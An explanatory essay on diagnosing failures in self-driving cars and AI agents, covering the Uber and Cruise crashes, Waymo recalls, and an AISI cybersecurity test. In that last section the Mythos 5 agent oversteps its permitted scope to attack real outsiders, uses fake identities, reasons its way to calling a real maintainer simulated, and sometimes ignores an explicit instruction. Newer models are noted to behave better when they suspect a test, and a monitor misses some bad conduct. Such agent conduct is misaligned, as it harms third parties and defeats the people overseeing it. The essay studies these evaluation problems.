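On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sequence below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

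| Seconds before impact | What the system represented | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle | drove on |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | by turns a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, either stationary or keeping to the next lane | drove on |
| 1.5 | an unknown, stationary object partly in the lane | planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | a bicycle moving into the car's path | held back braking for one second |
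| 0.2 | a collision it could no longer avoid | began to slow gently and sounded an alert |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the predictive model failed. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the board's finding that the system tracked her until the crash but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. DeepLearning.AI's article *Blind Spot* explains that the software reset its tracking with each new label, so it repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system wasn't programmed to react to jaywalkers. The same article lists "pedestrian" among the changing labels, which conflicts with the board's finding. This discrepancy affects the diagnosis because a car that had recognized a pedestrian in the road and kept going would have a much worse decision rule.

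The decision rule failed too. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow gently and leave any further action to the safety driver. Fortune (2019) reports that the driver was watching a video on a phone.

A rough calculation shows how much each fault mattered. Suppose the car was travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second squared, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act. The car then needs about 26 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.5 seconds at its initial speed. Adding the one-second delay gives 2.5 seconds. A correct forecast more than 2.5 seconds before the collision would therefore have prevented it, even with the delay.

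With the same faulty forecasts but no delay, the car would have braked 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 21 metres away. This would have reduced the speed at impact to about 19 mph, from the 39 mph the NTSB reported, and given Herzberg about a third of a second more to get clear. Correcting the rule alone would therefore probably have made the crash less severe, whereas correcting the model alone would have prevented it.

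The two faults were also connected. Uber had added the delay because the model produced too many false alarms, so removing the delay first could have made its test cars brake hard often and without reason. It made more sense to improve the forecasts before removing the delay, or to release both changes together.

According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This completes only the first part of the test, showing that the revised system handles the original scene. Because the revision changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change was responsible. It also doesn't show whether the new software would handle a person pushing a shopping trolley, or how often it brakes without cause.

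### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped after detecting the person but misclassified the event as a side-impact collision, which triggered the pull-over manoeuvre. According to the US Department of Justice, the taxi's detection system did not detect that she was underneath it. The two accounts are compatible, since a system can detect someone in front of a car and fail to detect her underneath it a moment later. Both place the immediate fault in the predictive model, which misclassified the collision and missed the person under the car.

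Given that picture, pulling over was an understandable choice, because a taxi stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But the decision rule allowed the car to move with too little certainty. Suppose that blocking the lane counts as 1 unit of harm and moving with a person underneath counts as 1,000. By the same reasoning as for the braking threshold, the car should move only if the probability that someone is there is below 1 in 1,000. An estimate that low is unjustified when the car detected a person just before a collision and can't locate her afterwards.

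The model and action selection therefore both failed. Repairing either could have prevented the dragging, whereas in Tempe only repairing the model would have been enough. If the model had included the person underneath, the planner should have kept the vehicle stopped. A rule to remain stopped after any collision involving a person would also have kept it stopped, even with the model wrong. Neither repair would have prevented the first impact, which needs its own diagnosis.

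The stricter rule is easier to verify because it works even when the detector misses something. However, a taxi that stays stopped after every light scrape could block an ambulance, so the test cases should include minor collisions with nobody near the car. An evaluator should also test the detector with people lying beside and beneath the vehicle, because if the detector is left unrepaired, the rule is the only protection.

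### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. In December, Waymo filed a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. By then, Austin's school district had reported five illegal passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 because incidents had continued after the fix. Waymo's June and November 2026 recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

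A driving error of any of these three types could come from either part of the system:

| Error | Failure to recognize | Failure to respond | Diagnosis from the behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | misses the flashing lights or the stop arm | reads them correctly but sets off too soon | in Atlanta, not a complete failure to detect the bus; otherwise too little to tell |
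| Entering a closed freeway lane | misses the cones or doesn't take them for a closure | represents the closure but plans a path through it | too little to tell |
| Disobeying an officer's hand signals | misses the officer or misreads the gesture | reads the gesture but follows the traffic light | too little to tell |

The Atlanta car's stop suggests that it detected the bus, since it would otherwise have had no reason to stop there. But it may have stopped for a large obstacle without recognizing that the lights and stop arm required it to stay stopped. An evaluator could test this by inserting the correct fact, "bus with active signals", into the recorded scene and checking whether the planner still drives on. Inserting a marked lane closure or a correctly labelled gesture would test the other two errors in the same way.

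Incidents after a repair show that the problem persists, but the repair may still have reduced it. Suppose a fleet illegally passed 20 buses in 10,000 encounters before an update and 5 in 5,000 encounters after it. The rate has halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%. Yet if the update had no effect, five or fewer of the 25 violations would still fall in the second period about 11% of the time. An outsider who didn't know how many stopped buses the cars met couldn't calculate either rate. Judged by counts alone, almost any update would look successful during school holidays, because the cars would meet fewer stopped buses.

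A record without violations after the repair is convincing only if it covers enough encounters. By the rule of three, it takes about 1,500 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below the old 0.2%, and about 15,000 to show a tenfold improvement. Staged tests with real buses can supply some of these encounters if they vary the road layout, the light and the side from which the car approaches. Fleet crash rates can't replace these encounters, because a fleet may have few injury crashes and still regularly pass school buses illegally.

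### Replaying a language-model agent's security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations unconnected to the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model targeted a real software maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

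The test's design contributed to the incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general-release models were off. XenoSpectrum adds that the instructions for some exercises mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off-limits. An evaluator should look for such faults before blaming the agent, since they can leave it with no permitted way to finish. The agent is still at fault if it turns to outsiders instead of reporting that it is stuck.

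During the incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it believed this, the fault would lie in the predictive model, and better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. They stopped the run just before the decisive action and edited the summary of earlier work that an agent receives when its record grows too long, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From each edited version, they either let the agent continue with simulated tools and no internet, or asked it directly about the target. This method combines a paired test with a replay in which only the facts change.

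It took about four edits for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the permitted scope. Even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed run. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, but Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Supplying more facts would therefore be a poor repair, because the fault isn't simply missing information. Nor can we attribute the fault entirely to the decision rule, because the agent may have represented the situation differently while working than when asked about it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often justified its actions with bad inferences. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers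 use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the agent's wish to complete the task shaped its beliefs about the situation. If they are right, action selection was corrupting the predictive model, and correcting the model's facts one at a time would not be a lasting repair.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they lacked details of the model's training and relied on its own written reasoning and answers. The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three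 models.

Anthropic broadly agrees about what happened. It says unauthorized actions affected real people or organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, and it described the conduct in the worst run as "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026). Anthropic rated that run about as serious as an earlier incident of its own, but somewhat less of a departure from the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

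### Whether newer models have been repaired

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to newer Claude models' better behavior, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test.

AISI's larger experiment shows why this is hard to settle. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each reached the final stage of an unauthorized attack on an outsider. It also sorted the reasons the models gave for stopping before that stage.

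| Model | Runs that reached the final stage | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
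| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5's reasons look much better, but the newer Claude models also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects such a test would get the same score as one that Anthropic had repaired.

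By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% figure may overestimate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI still recommends treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated, since Mythos 5 made a similar claim about a real person.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a newer Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's exercises, the rates were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. The definitions and scenarios differ, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but anyone who saw only AISI's would think the fault was almost gone. New scenarios that models can't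 tell from ordinary work, and records of real use, would provide more convincing evidence.

### Logs and disclosures for an outside evaluator

The Cruise case shows the risk of relying on a company's summary of a failure. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company didn't disclose in a meeting the morning after the crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video of it but hadn't pointed out the dragging, and that transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's view that the evidence so far didn't establish an intention to mislead. Cruise later accepted criminal responsibility, in a deferred prosecution agreement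 with the US Department of Justice, for a report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. An evaluator with the raw sensor data and a timeline could have found the dragging without relying on Cruise to disclose it.

A company can miss failures even when it searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. The search missed a set of records, and a fourth case was discovered only while staff were assembling material for METR to review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. Its agreement with METR covers records from outside the incident period and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. This is a sensible model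 because an evaluator who receives only the incidents a company has already identified can't check whether the company missed others.

Privacy and security limit what a company can publish. AISI and Anthropic therefore gave a few researchers in each organization the unredacted records and a larger group a redacted version, and AISI is also sharing the records with METR. Written reasoning was essential to AISI's analysis, but a log must also record the actions and their real effects independently of that reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable.

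| Record | What an evaluator can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Timed sensor data, or the messages and files an agent received | whether a competent system could have detected the problem |
| Every forecast, label and confidence level, including discarded ones | what the system detected, and when |
| The actions it considered, their scores, and any rule that delayed or blocked one | whether it failed to respond to a correct forecast |
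| The actions it carried out and their effects, logged outside the system | whether its own account is accurate |
| Instructions from people, including remote operators | whether a person's mistake caused the action |
| Software version, settings, prompts and saved state | whether a replay matches the original run |
| Similar encounters that ended without an incident | how often the system fails, before and after a repair |

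Companies are least likely to volunteer records of uneventful encounters, because nobody has a reason to report them. To check the school-bus repair, an outside evaluator would need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered under each software version, and a sample of the recordings to verify the count.
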